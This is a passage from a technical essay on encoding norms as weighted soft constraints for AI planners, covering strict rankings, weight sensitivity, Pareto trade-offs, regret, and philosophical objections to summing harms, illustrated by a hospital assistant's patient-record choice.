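The first two rules have one violation band each, and the other ten have 31 each. The weights therefore range from 1 for the schedule to 2⁵¹, about 2.3 quadrillion, for the car's own limits. The ranking and the bands determine these weights, since nobody could sensibly choose a number like 2⁵¹ by judgement.

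In one simulation, a car turning left at a busy intersection pulls aside for an ambulance, returns to its lane, brakes hard when another driver cuts in, and then follows that driver through. This seems reasonable, but the same ranking would give a worse result in the earlier three-rule example, which put progress above staying in the lane. Staying in the lane now outranks both traffic flow and the schedule, so if the car couldn't pass the broken-down vehicle without leaving its lane, it would have to wait behind it. Switching the order of two rules can therefore affect the car's behavior as much as changing a weight.

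Halder and colleagues compared their single score with the level-by-level method on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The single score took 0.38 seconds on average and the level-by-level method took 4.9 seconds. The level-by-level method also found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios, probably because of the solver more than the method itself. The solver tries random trajectories and, at each level, discards those that do worse on higher-ranked rules, so it can run out of trajectories. A solver such as Z3 wouldn't fail this way if it had time to finish, because the plan it found at one level still satisfies the constraints at the next.

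Even 0.38 seconds is too slow for the simulation, where the car makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds. A faster computer or less frequent planning might solve this.

The comparison didn't include a planner with hand-picked weights. Halder and colleagues reject such weights because good values vary from one scenario to another, are easy to misinterpret, and depend on the units of measurement. They also note that a weighted sum can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose three plans have violations of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules. With weights a and b, the middle plan's weighted total is 6a + 6b, but the smaller of the other two totals is never more than 5a + 5b, so no weights can select the compromise. The criticism is fair, but a strict ranking doesn't select the compromise either.

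Their method also needs some numbers, because the designer has to choose the bands for each rule and decide how the length of a violation compares with its size. These choices are easier to explain than a weight of 2.3 quadrillion, since a traffic engineer can say which speeds are practically equivalent.

### Rankings from law and ethics

A designer could also look for an existing ranking. Lawyers rank a constitution above a statute and a statute above a local regulation, and they usually let a specific rule override a general one. Like fines, these rankings are public, but they mostly determine which rule applies. If a statute overrides a regulation, someone who follows the statute is not in breach of the regulation, so a designer would encode the override as an exception and not as a violation on a lower level.

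Legal rankings also leave many conflicts open. The rules about lanes, speed and priority at intersections may all be in the same traffic code, which doesn't rank them. Some work on logic-based ethical planning ranks an agent's values instead, and compares plans on the most important value first. The designer then has to justify that ranking.

Sometimes nobody can justify a complete ranking of the rules. Halder and colleagues mention rulebooks, which let a designer leave some rules unranked relative to each other. The planner may then find several plans, none better than the others, and someone still has to choose between them.

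### One serious violation against many small ones

The main objection to strict ranking is that a single violation on a high level outweighs any number of violations below it. With redaction on the top level, the assistant would send a thousand records late to avoid sending one unredacted. Under the twelve traffic rules, a car that had to either cross the edge of its lane or enter an intersection when another vehicle has priority would enter the intersection, provided that doing so broke none of the first five rules. Few people would defend that choice, though whether many small wrongs can ever outweigh a grave one is a moral question.

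Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the probability of a collision varies continuously and even a tiny difference in risk can override every lower-ranked norm. A car that ranks avoiding collisions first therefore never leaves the garage, since any trip adds some risk.

One reply is to put norms on the same level when they should be able to outweigh each other. Hatschka and colleagues suggest this for cases where one norm matters more than any of three others but no more than all three together. Each of the three gets weight k, and the first gets 3k. The designer still needs weights, but only within that level, where the norms may be similar enough to compare.

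Another reply is to set a tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method from Neufeld's earlier work in which each objective has a threshold. Any action that reaches the threshold is good enough, and the next objective decides among those actions. A car that accepted any trip with a collision risk below one in a million would leave the garage.

However, the solver will use all of a tolerance even for a small gain on the next level, because the tolerance isn't restricted to cases where a lot is at stake. Suppose the assistant may send one record in the batch unredacted. Plan A is then allowed, and it wins because none of its records are late. The assistant sends a patient's record unredacted to avoid one late record and two missing signatures.

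Neufeld and colleagues (2026) soften the whole ranking instead. They score each policy by multiplying its compliance with each norm by bʷ and adding the results, where w is the norm's rank and b is a number the designer chooses. A very large b gives a strict ranking. With b = 10, one percentage point of compliance with a norm counts as much as ten percentage points with a norm one rank lower.

One test used a Pac-Man who must eat a ghost before he scores 100 points, while a lower-ranked norm forbids eating ghosts that aren't blue. Raising b, which makes the ranking closer to strict, made him follow the higher norm only slightly more often and the lower norm much less often.

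Without the exception for blue ghosts, the two norms conflict directly, and the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. With one learning algorithm, he ate an average of 1.03 ghosts per game and broke the higher-ranked norm in only 4% of games. With another, he ate an average of 0.09 ghosts, broke the higher-ranked norm in 41% of games and won 18%. Both algorithms used the same ranking, so stating the right priorities didn't ensure that the agent learned to follow them, whereas a MaxSAT solver that runs to completion does follow the ranking it receives.

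## How far the plan depends on the weights

Weights from any of these sources are approximate. One careful person could give the redaction norm a weight of 5 and another a 6, and neither would be wrong. The difference matters only if it changes which plan has the lowest total weight of violated norms, so its effect depends on which plans are available.

For the patient's record, the hard constraints leave two minimal violation sets, {redact} and {send by 18:00, sign-off}. The assistant therefore sends the record unredacted exactly when

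$$w(\text{redact}) < w(\text{on time}) + w(\text{sign-off}) .$$

| Weights (redact, on time, sign-off) | Cost of sending unredacted | Cost of redacting | Record goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 5 | 7 | unredacted |
| 50, 40, 30 | 50 | 70 | unredacted |
| 5, 3, 4 | 5 | 7 | unredacted |
| 5, 3, 1 | 5 | 4 | redacted |
| 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 5 | either way |

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the plan. The weights 5, 4, 3 and 5, 3, 1 rank the norms in the same order but lead to opposite plans, while 5, 3, 4 leads to the same plan as 5, 4, 3 despite ranking the norms differently. Knowing which norms matter more is therefore not enough to determine the plan, unless the designer adds the lexicographic rule that lower norms can't together outweigh a higher one.

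Suppose the hospital scores its norms from 1 to 5, with redaction highest, the deadline next and the signature lowest. Of the ten ways to do this, three lead to a redacted record, three to an unredacted one, and four to a tie.

The record goes out unredacted when redaction carries less than half of the total weight. Redaction's share is 5/12, or 42%, with weights 5, 4, 3 and 5/9, or 56%, with 5, 3, 1. *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026) calls the set of weights for which a given plan is optimal that plan's weight set component. If a designer starts from 5, 4, 3 and changes only one weight, the unredacted plan stops being optimal when redaction rises above 7, the deadline falls below 2 or the signature falls below 1.

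These limits are specific to one situation. On a day when no doctor is available, every plan breaks the sign-off norm, so the choice depends only on the redaction norm and the deadline. With the weights still at 5, 4 and 3, sending unredacted now breaks norms with a total weight of 8, while redacting breaks norms with a total weight of 7, so the assistant redacts. A designer who has checked the weights in one situation can't assume that the result holds in another.

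### One norm written as two clauses

A programmer might replace "redact the record" with two clauses, "remove the name" and "remove the diagnosis", and give each the old weight of 5. Sending the record unredacted now breaks both clauses, for a total weight of 10, against 7 for the alternative, so the assistant redacts even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

The same thing happens if two departments each enter the redaction rule, or if privacy rules come from a statute with many articles while the punctuality rule is a single sentence in a staff handbook. Each extra clause adds to its topic's total weight, even if nobody meant to give that topic more importance. One simple check is to add up the weights by topic and see whether the totals look right.

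Giving each half a weight of 2.5 restores the old plan, provided that redaction removes the name and the diagnosis together. Bjørner and Phan also make the weights of the copies add up to the original, so that the solver's own splitting of clauses is harmless. But if the assistant could remove the name before 18:00 and leave the diagnosis in, the solver would choose a new plan that breaks only one clause, for a penalty of 2.5. That may be an improvement, since partial redaction protects the patient better than none, but it is a different policy, and the programmer may have thought the change was only tidying up.

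### What the solver settles without the weights

Suppose that some plan satisfies the hard constraints, and that each norm has its own positive weight, which counts at most once however the plan breaks the norm. Then two things hold.

Every optimal plan has a minimal violation set, since otherwise another feasible plan would break only some of the same norms and cost less.

Conversely, every minimal violation set is optimal for some weights. Suppose V is a minimal violation set of k norms, each with weight 1, and every other norm has weight k + 1. If a plan breaks exactly the norms in V, the broken norms have a total weight of k. If it breaks any norm outside V, the total is at least k + 1. A plan that breaks only norms in V must break all of them, since V is minimal. The optimal plans are therefore exactly those with violation set V.

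For the patient's record, weights of 3 for redaction and 1 for each of the others make {send by 18:00, sign-off} optimal. Weights of 1 for redaction and 2 for each of the others make {redact} optimal.

The solver rules out plans with needless breaches, and the weights determine which of the remaining plans it chooses. Anyone who can set the weights freely can make the solver return any plan that has no needless breaches, with a valid proof that the plan is optimal. There can be many such plans. By Sperner's theorem, which limits the size of a family of sets in which none contains another, ten norms can have up to 252 minimal violation sets and twenty can have up to 184,756. Hard constraints usually leave far fewer, but the method does not guarantee this.

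Guerreiro, Cortes and colleagues point out in *Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets* (2022) that the smallest of these sets solves the unweighted problem. With equal weights, the solution is therefore {redact}, which has one member to the other set's two.

### Plans that no weights can select

The second half of the result fails when a norm's penalty grows with the number of breaches. Suppose the assistant sends records to two clinics, A and B, with one punctuality norm for each clinic and a penalty for every late record. Three plans are possible, with late-record counts at A and B of (0, 3), (3, 0) and (2, 2).

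With positive weights a and b, the plans have penalties of 3b, 3a and 2a + 2b. The smaller of the first two is at most their average, 1.5(a + b), which is less than 2(a + b). So no choice of weights selects (2, 2), as with the compromise between two traffic rules in the previous section. The hospital might still want (2, 2), because a clinic may be able to cope with two late records but have to cancel an afternoon's appointments after the third.

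The plan (2, 2) is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan does at least as well for both clinics and better for one. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that every plan minimizing a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal plans may not minimize any such sum. Researchers call these plans "unsupported". In problems with many yes/no choices, the number of unsupported plans may grow exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025). A designer who searches for plans by trying many weights could therefore miss most of the compromises.

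Guerreiro and colleagues' encoding avoids this problem, though they developed it to list all Pareto-optimal results. It gives each clinic the soft clauses "fewer than one late record", "fewer than two" and "fewer than three", instead of one soft clause per late record. They prove that the minimal violation sets of this encoding correspond one to one with the Pareto-optimal results. Each clause can be broken at most once, so the two-way result applies again, and some weights must select (2, 2).

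| Late records (A, B) | Each clause has weight 1 | "Fewer than three" has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The higher weight makes the penalty for a clinic's third late record three times the penalty for its first. Someone still has to choose that number, but the encoding can now express what the hospital wants.

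Clinics that receive hundreds of records would need hundreds of clauses. Guerreiro and colleagues reduce this number by using only some of the thresholds, spaced further apart as the counts rise. If each threshold is roughly double the previous one, then for every feasible plan, a complete list of the minimal violation sets still yields a plan with at most twice as many breaches of each norm.

### A test for a single decision

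To find out how wrong the weights can be before the current plan stops being optimal, a designer can run the solver once more. The second run adds a hard constraint that the new plan must keep at least one of the norms the current plan breaks. The margin for error is the new minimum cost minus the old one.

For the patient's record, the current plan breaks only redaction, so the extra constraint is simply "redact". The new minimum is 7, and the gap is 2. These lines do the same for any list of norms when added to the Z3 program from the first section:

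```python
norms = [(r, 5), (t <= 18, 4), (s, 3)]

def broken(model):
    return [(f, w) for f, w in norms
            if not is_true(model.eval(f, model_completion=True))]

first = broken(m)
opt.add(Or([f for f, w in first]))     # keep at least one of these
if opt.check() == sat:
    second = broken(opt.model())
    print(sum(w for f, w in second) - sum(w for f, w in first))   # 2
```

The current plan stays optimal under any changes whose absolute sizes add up to less than the gap, as long as all the weights remain positive. To see why, let V be its violation set, G the gap and δₙ the change in the weight of norm n. If a rival plan with violation set V′ keeps some norm in V, it used to cost at least G more than the current plan. The changes can reduce that difference by at most the sum of their sizes:

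$$w_{\text{new}}(V') - w_{\text{new}}(V) \;\ge\; G - \sum_n |\delta_n| \;>\; 0 .$$

A plan that breaks every norm in V can't have a lower total weight of broken norms than the current plan, which breaks only those. If the second run returns "unsatisfiable", every feasible plan breaks all of V, so the current plan is optimal for any positive weights.

Raising the redaction weight by 1 and lowering the other two weights by 0.4 each makes a total change of 1.8, which is less than the gap of 2. The costs become 6 and 6.2, so the plan stays the same. Raising the redaction weight by 2 on its own produces a tie, so the limit can't be any looser.

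Dividing the gap by the total weight gives a more useful figure than the gap alone, which would grow from 2 to 20 if every weight were multiplied by 10. Here the figure is 2/12, so the plan stays the same if every weight is accurate to within about 17%. For the weights 5, 3 and 1, the plan is to redact the record, the gap is 1, and the figure is 1/9, or about 11%.

Those margins are narrow compared with the errors in earlier sections. When Kasenberg and Scheutz inferred two weights that were actually equal, their program made one twice the other, so each was wrong by about a third. A language model's "high" could reasonably mean two or three times its "medium".

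The test also covers some norms left out of the encoding. Adding a norm whose weight is below the gap can't make the assistant keep any norm it now breaks, although the assistant might also break a lighter norm to keep the new one. The second redaction clause could reverse the plan because its weight of 5 was above the gap of 2. The test can't detect a wrong hard constraint or a plan that nobody encoded.

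### Ties

A gap of 0 means that two plans are tied, which can't be seen from the solver's first answer. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Z3 would return one of the two plans without indicating that the other is equally good. Which one it returns could depend on the order of the clauses or the version of the solver, as in the Taiwanese penalty cases.

Small whole-number weights make ties common. If the hospital can give each of the three norms any weight from 1 to 5, without having to rank them, 10 of the 125 combinations produce a tie. Weights with decimals make exact ties rarer, but the difference between 5.01 and 5 is still a poor reason to send someone's diagnosis unredacted.

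A tie-breaking rule at least makes the assistant's behavior repeatable. In Z3, the designer can put the rule in a second group of soft constraints. But "break as few norms as possible" favors the unredacted record, while "keep the heaviest norm" favors the redacted one. Choosing the rule is therefore another judgement about norms, and it should be examined as carefully as the weights.

### Weights known only as ranges

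Sometimes a designer can give a range for each weight but no single number. The designer can then draw weights at random from the ranges and count how often each plan is optimal. If the patient-record weights can each be up to 20% higher or lower than 5, 4 and 3, with every value equally likely, the optimal plan changes in one draw in 360. If they can be up to 50% higher or lower, it changes in 17.5% of draws.

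Sampling is much less informative without a starting point, because the percentages then reflect the sampling rule as much as the norms. If the weights are drawn evenly from all sets that add up to 1, the unredacted plan wins three times in four. Among only the draws that rank redaction first, the deadline second and the signature third, the redacted plan wins three times in four. If each weight is instead drawn independently between 0 and 1 under the same ranking, each plan wins half the time.

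The designer can also guard against the worst case by choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. A plan's regret is how much its total penalty exceeds that of the best plan under the weights that turn out to be right. *Linear Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the largest regret always occurs with the weights at the ends of their ranges. For an optimizer that minimizes the total penalty, the worst case puts the norms the plan breaks at their highest weights and the others at their lowest.

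Suppose the weight of redaction is between 4 and 8, the deadline between 3 and 5, and the signature between 1 and 4. Sending the record unredacted has a largest regret of 8 − (3 + 1) = 4, and redacting it has a largest regret of (5 + 4) − 4 = 5. A designer who minimizes the largest regret would therefore choose the unredacted plan. With only two minimal violation sets, this rule always agrees with using the middle of each range, so computing regret can change the choice only when there are three or more.

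Solving the regret problem can take a lot of computation. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) proves that a restricted version of the problem for SAT is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even when every range starts and ends at 0 or 1. This class covers problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible response, and computer scientists expect that no moderate number of calls to a SAT solver can solve the hardest of them. For a handful of norms, though, a program can list the minimal violation sets and compare them.

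### Listing the rival plans

Minimal violation sets don't depend on the weights, so a designer can list them before choosing the weights. One common procedure starts with any feasible plan and tries to keep more norms, one at a time, until no more can be added. The norms still broken form a minimal violation set. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes this step as "growing" a satisfiable set. The procedure then adds a hard constraint requiring later plans to keep at least one of the broken norms, and starts again.

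For the patient's record, the first plan might break all three norms. The program can add redaction, but after that it can add neither of the others, so it records {send by 18:00, sign-off}. The next plan has to keep at least one of those two. It might send the record on time but unsigned and unredacted. The program can add the signature but not redaction, so it records {redact}. No plan can redact the record and also keep one of the other two norms, so the list is complete.

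The conflicts lead to the same list. Redaction clashes with the deadline and, separately, with the signature. Any plan has to break at least one norm in each pair, and the minimal ways to do so are to break redaction or to break the other two. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states the general rule that the minimal correction subsets are exactly the minimal sets that include a member of every minimal conflict. A designer who knows the conflicts can therefore see which weights need to be compared, which in this case means only the weight of redaction against the combined weight of the other two norms.

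When norms count repeated breaches, listing sets of individual breaches produces too many plans. One plan might be late with record 1, and another with records 2 and 3. Both violation sets are minimal, but the second plan has more late records and does no better on any other norm. Guerreiro and colleagues report that most minimal sets in the ordinary encoding have this flaw, so they developed the other encoding.

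Z3 can also search for the trade-offs directly. In its Pareto mode, which Bjørner and Phan describe, the solver finds a plan, then repeatedly looks for another that is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. When it can't find one, it returns the last plan, excludes every plan that isn't better than that one on at least one objective, and continues. With a separate objective for each clinic, this search would find (2, 2) without any weights.

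Finding all the optimal trade-offs can take much longer than finding one plan. Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, measured this for a simulated robot on a 10 × 10 grid. They used a graph search instead of MaxSAT to weigh the cost of the robot's actions against a user's preferences about its tasks. In 100 random trials with two tasks, finding one plan took 0.0075 seconds and finding all the optimal trade-offs took 0.009. With eight tasks, the times were 36.5 and 348 seconds.

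### Measurements on larger problems

Studies that vary the weights in MaxSAT or MaxSMT and record how the plan changes are hard to find, and the nearest ones don't concern norms. Outside MaxSAT, Kasenberg and Scheutz's agent had norms and took a different route for each of four sets of weights, but its grid had only nine cells. Halder and colleagues claim that good weights vary between driving scenarios, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't measure it themselves.

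In another experiment, Amorese and Lahijanian gave a robot five delivery tasks, two of which conflicted, and set penalties for falling short. For example, the penalty was 15 units for leaving out one person's delivery and 20 for abandoning one of the two conflicting tasks. They gave double weight to the penalties for that conflicting task. The robot had three optimal trade-offs, but Amorese and Lahijanian didn't test whether a different multiplier would have changed these.

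The most detailed figures come from *ParetoChat*, which includes a test on historical data from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. In one case, the optimizer assigned 349 orders to 284 couriers. A user asked for different compromises, and a language model turned each request into weights for travel time to pickups, delivery delay and pickup delay. The table shows the total minutes for the six plans that used weights.

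| Weight of travel time ÷ weight of delivery delay | Travel to pickups | Delivery delay | Pickup delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 350 | 158 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 340 | 166 | 0 |
| 1.07 | 329 | 177 | 0 |
| 2.73 | 314 | 204 | 9 |
| 4.83 | 307 | 230 | 9 |
| 10.00 | 286 | 368 | 9 |

Every change in the ratio produced a different plan, though the weight of the pickup delay also varied. The first three plans are very close. With equal weights, the second and third both total 506 minutes and the first totals 508 (the paper doesn't give these totals). Equal weights therefore don't determine a single plan, even in a real case with hundreds of orders. The exact tie may be an artifact, because the figures are in whole minutes and the optimizer doesn't guarantee the best answer. The user was also looking for different plans, and six requests can't show how often an accidental error would matter.

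Kumar and colleagues studied the regret from using a learned MaxSAT problem in place of the true one. They prove that a program which learns to label plans correctly also keeps this regret low, but their definition doesn't separate wrong weights from wrong clauses. If only the weights are wrong and their errors add up to E, the plan the solver picks is at most E worse than the best plan, measured by the correct weights. So when two plans are nearly tied, a small error can easily change which one the solver picks, but the plan it picks can be only slightly worse than the best one.

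That is a good reason not to worry about every small gap, but a small gap can still matter to the patient. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, redacting the record instead of sending it unredacted is a mistake of 2 units, yet that choice determines whether the record arrives late or strangers can read the patient's diagnosis.

### What to show a person

A person who has to approve the plan needs to see the rival plan and the weight at which the choice would change. The assistant handling the patient's record could write: "I plan to send the record now, signed but unredacted. The alternative is to redact it and send it late without a signature. I would switch if the weight on redaction, now 5, were above 7." The doctor may have no opinion about the weights, but can probably say which plan is worse.

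When there are many rival results, a short list can leave out the one the person would have preferred. ParetoChat tested this with a simulated user, a language model guided by a hidden scoring rule. On problems with three objectives and an average of about 4,900 Pareto-optimal results, the simulated user looked at about six results and found the best one in 1 of 30 runs. When told to continue for at least 15 rounds, it looked at about 11 and found the best one in 9 of 30. Its final choices were still good, and the longer search reduced the average shortfall from 4.2% to 1.7% of the range between the worst and best results. A real person might lose patience sooner, or change their mind after seeing what is possible.

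The gap can help decide when to ask. The assistant could act alone if the gap is more than, say, a third of the total weight, and otherwise ask the doctor. The gap for the patient's record is one sixth, so the record would go to the doctor, who is there until 18:00 to sign it anyway. Asking takes too long for a car with an ambulance behind it, so the designer has to decide the close cases one by one beforehand.

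## What the weights claim about values

A doctor who learns that the assistant would redact if the weight on redaction were above 7 may ask what the 7 measures. The solver only adds and compares weights, but this relies on assumptions about norms. Using a weighted sum means assuming that any two soft norms trade off at a fixed rate, that several breaches together are exactly as bad as the sum of each alone, and that enough small breaches outweigh any soft norm. The sum also doesn't represent anything owed to people for the norms the chosen plan breaks. Engesser and Ciabattoni describe their objective as "a sort of utilitarian perspective" that combines violations into one measure of harm. Philosophers have disputed all of these assumptions, mostly without considering computers.

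### A fixed rate between any two norms

With weights of 5 for redaction and 4 for the deadline, and each record penalized separately, four unredacted records carry the same total penalty as five late ones. This ratio is the same whether the records mention a sprained ankle or an HIV test.

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argues that duties don't have fixed strengths of this kind. He describes "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises and not harming others, which count for or against an act but can give way to a stronger duty. For example, you should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so lets you prevent a serious accident. Ross contrasts this with Kant's view, which allows no such exceptions, and with G. E. Moore's view that the right act is whichever produces the most good. Against Moore, he says that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger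 would do equal good, he would not hesitate to keep the promise.

A weighted sum is compatible with Ross's view on that point, because "keep promises" can have a weight separate from any good the promise does. So the label "utilitarian" fits less well than it first seems. But for Ross, a duty's strength depends on the circumstances, and a person in a conflict can only study the situation until they reach a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is stronger. A programmer can imitate this up to a point by giving trivial and serious promises different weights, but has to guess beforehand which circumstances will matter.

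Ross expects the objection that his theory offers no principle for settling conflicts. He replies that Moore's theory has the same problem, since a choice between knowledge and pleasure also rests on an opinion that one of them is the greater good. The weights in MaxSAT are also somebody's opinion.

Other philosophers doubt that values have a common measure. The usual word for this is "incommensurable". Chang (2013) says in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates two of them. In the weaker sense, which Chang has used, people can rank two things but can't say how much better one is. In the stronger sense, which Joseph Raz has used, people can't rank the two things.

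The weaker kind causes little trouble for MaxSAT. The solver uses only the order of 5 and 7, not the distance between them, so the hospital only has to supply a ranking of violation sets that some weights reproduce. The stronger kind is a real problem, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger.

Suppose a doctor can't say which plan for the patient's record is better, and the designer treats this as a tie, choosing weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the designer then adds a norm of weight 0.1 for including a cover letter, which only the late plan leaves time to write, the tie disappears and the solver chooses to redact. But if the doctor still can't say which plan is better, she never thought they were equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Raz would say that the plans are incomparable. Chang would say that they may be "on a par", which means, as Carlson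 explains in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, that they are comparable although neither is better and they aren't equally good.

*Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) distinguishes two rules for when an agent may perform an act. The first permits an act only if it is at least as good as every alternative, and the second permits it if no alternative is better. When neither plan is better and they aren't equal, the first rule forbids both, so an assistant that has to act at 17:00 needs the second, which permits both.

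A designer can approximate that rule by giving each weight a range and accepting any plan that is optimal for some weights within the ranges. A cover letter then doesn't rule out either plan. But the ranges look the same whether privacy and punctuality have no common scale or the designer hasn't made up her mind.

### Costs that add up

Let A, B and C be sets of norms, where C has no norm in common with A or B, and let w(A) be the total weight of the norms in A. Then

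$$w(A) < w(B) \iff w(A \cup C) < w(B \cup C),$$

because the same amount, w(C), goes onto both sides. If breaking A is better than breaking B, then breaking A and C must be better than breaking B and C. The norms that both plans break can't affect the comparison.

This can be wrong. Suppose the assistant has a fourth norm, "encrypt the file", with weight 2. If the record is redacted, sending it unencrypted is less bad than sending it late, because an eavesdropper would learn little. If the record is unredacted, sending it unencrypted is worse than sending it late. No weights for the individual norms can produce both judgements, because encryption would have to weigh less than the deadline for the first and more for the second.

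The fix is one more soft constraint, "redacted or encrypted", which a plan breaks only if it breaks both norms. In Z3, with `e` for "encrypted", the constraint is `opt.add_soft(Or(r, e), weight=3)`.

| Norms broken | Cost without the extra constraint | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| encryption | 2 | 2 |
| deadline | 4 | 4 |
| redaction and deadline | 9 | 9 |
| redaction and encryption | 7 | 10 |

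Any weight above 2 for the combination would do.

The harms from two breaches can also overlap, so that the total is less than the sum of each alone. Once a patient's name has leaked, leaking the address too may do little further harm. If leaking either one should carry a penalty of 4 and leaking both a penalty of 5, the designer can give each norm a weight of 1 and add "keep both private" with a weight of 3. The penalty is then 1 + 3 for one leak and 1 + 1 + 3 for two.

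With enough constraints of this sort, MaxSAT can reproduce any penalties a designer assigns to sets of violations, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice. So the objection is weak against MaxSAT as a format, but much stronger against the usual practice of giving each norm only one weight. Twenty norms have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations, most of which no designer will consider.

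### Five norms that no weights fit

A ranking of violation sets can obey the condition above even when no set of weights produces it. Bruno de Finetti conjectured that judgements about which events are more likely always come from numerical probabilities if they obey the corresponding condition. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959. According to Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, suitable numbers always exist for up to four items, but for five or more items some rankings have none.

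One of their examples carries over to norms. A hospital gives logging the transfer a weight of 7, the signature 10, the deadline 16, encryption 20 and redaction 22, and ranks all 32 possible violation sets by their total weights. The set that breaks the logging and signature norms totals 17, the set that breaks only encryption totals 20, and no other set falls between them. The hospital then reverses the order of these two sets because it thinks an unlogged, unsigned transfer is worse than an unencrypted one. To satisfy the condition, it must also reverse the order when both sets include a breach of the deadline norm, the redaction norm or both. Those pairs are also next to each other in the ranking, so nothing else changes.

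The new ranking obeys the condition everywhere, but it contains these four judgements:

| Less bad to break | Worse to break | Totals under the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| signature, deadline | logging, encryption | 26 and 27 |
| logging, redaction | signature, encryption | 29 and 30 |
| logging, signature, encryption | deadline, redaction | 37 and 38 |
| encryption | logging, signature | 20 and 17 |

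Logging, the signature and encryption appear twice in each of the first two columns, and the deadline and redaction appear once in each. The two columns therefore have the same total weight, whatever weights the norms are given. But every entry in the first column is supposed to weigh less than the entry beside it, and no weights can satisfy all of these comparisons, because the first column would then have a smaller total.

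The original counterexample, which Caradonna and Chambers (2024) reproduce in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, also consists of four comparisons that cancel out. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that a ranking that obeys the condition has weights exactly when no list of its comparisons cancels. Lists of two or three comparisons never cancel, as Edelman and colleagues note, so any list that does must have at least four.

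With five norms, it is always possible to choose weights that reverse no judgement, though they may turn some judgements into ties. Here the weights 7, 10, 14, 17 and 20 do this, turning all four rows of the table into ties. With six norms, sometimes no such weights exist.

A combination penalty also works in this case. If the designer keeps the old weights and adds "logged, or signed, or not encrypted" with a weight of 3.5, the totals reproduce the whole ranking (neither paper includes this calculation). But the new constraint is hard to interpret. It adds a penalty for an unlogged, unsigned transfer only if the file is encrypted, and a hospital could hardly defend that as a norm.

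Few people will rank 32 violation sets, so the result probably matters most for programs that fit weights to people's comparisons. If such a program finds no exact fit, the person may not have made a mistake in any one answer, and asking her to reconsider her answers one at a time may not help.

### Weights as a record of choices

One reply is that the weights only help to reproduce the choices the hospital would make, and don't measure anything. A weight of 5 for redaction is then like "utility" as economists often use the word, a summary of what someone would choose. On this reading, nobody has to believe that privacy and punctuality share a common scale.

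The theorem about cancelling comparisons gives the exact condition under which a ranking of violation sets can be read this way. Caradonna and Chambers study the more general problem of whether a person's choices fit a preference that obeys some extra condition. They also ask which unobserved comparisons all such preferences agree on. In one example, someone prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. If delaying both options equally never reverses a preference, this person must also prefer an apple today to a banana today, although nobody has observed that choice.

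The same question is useful for the clerk, whose three choices left open whether one late record is worse than three missing signatures. An assistant that treats the weights as a record of her choices should ask her about that conflict. A solver given the weights 5, 4 and 3 returns an answer without showing that her choices didn't settle it.

I think this reply shows at most that weights needn't involve a theory of value. The weights still imply that the hospital's choices are additive, and that in every conflict it would either have a preference or be strictly indifferent. If we accept the reply, the weights also can't justify a decision, which people may want them to do. A patient who asks why a stranger could read her diagnosis would learn only that the staff would have made the same choice.

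### Many small breaches against a large one

If one norm has weight W and another has a smaller weight w, then more than W/w breaches of the lighter norm outweigh one breach of the heavier. Raising the weight of the redaction norm from 5 to 5 million only increases the number of late records needed to outweigh one failure to redact.

Norcross defends an uncomfortable version of the general idea. He argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death, so consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should accept killing an innocent person to prevent that many headaches. He reasons that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to a mutilation that is worse than one death if enough people suffer it. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than one death.

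Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a comparison in the chain or give up transitivity. Rejecting the top comparison means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave an agent with no permissible choice. Norcross imagines a trolley driver who can kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people a headache. If each of these is worse than one of the others and better than the third, every choice is wrong. He adds that people accept higher speed limits, which cause a few deaths and make travel more convenient for many.

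Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that his supporting analogy is dubious. A designer who wants to resist the conclusion can do so in MaxSAT by capping the total weight of late records. With weights of 2 for "no late records", 1 for "fewer than two", 0.5 for "fewer than three" and so on, the total stays below 4 however many records are late, so late records can never outweigh a redaction norm of weight 5. This breaks a link in the chain, but the hundredth patient then counts for almost nothing despite waiting as long as the first.

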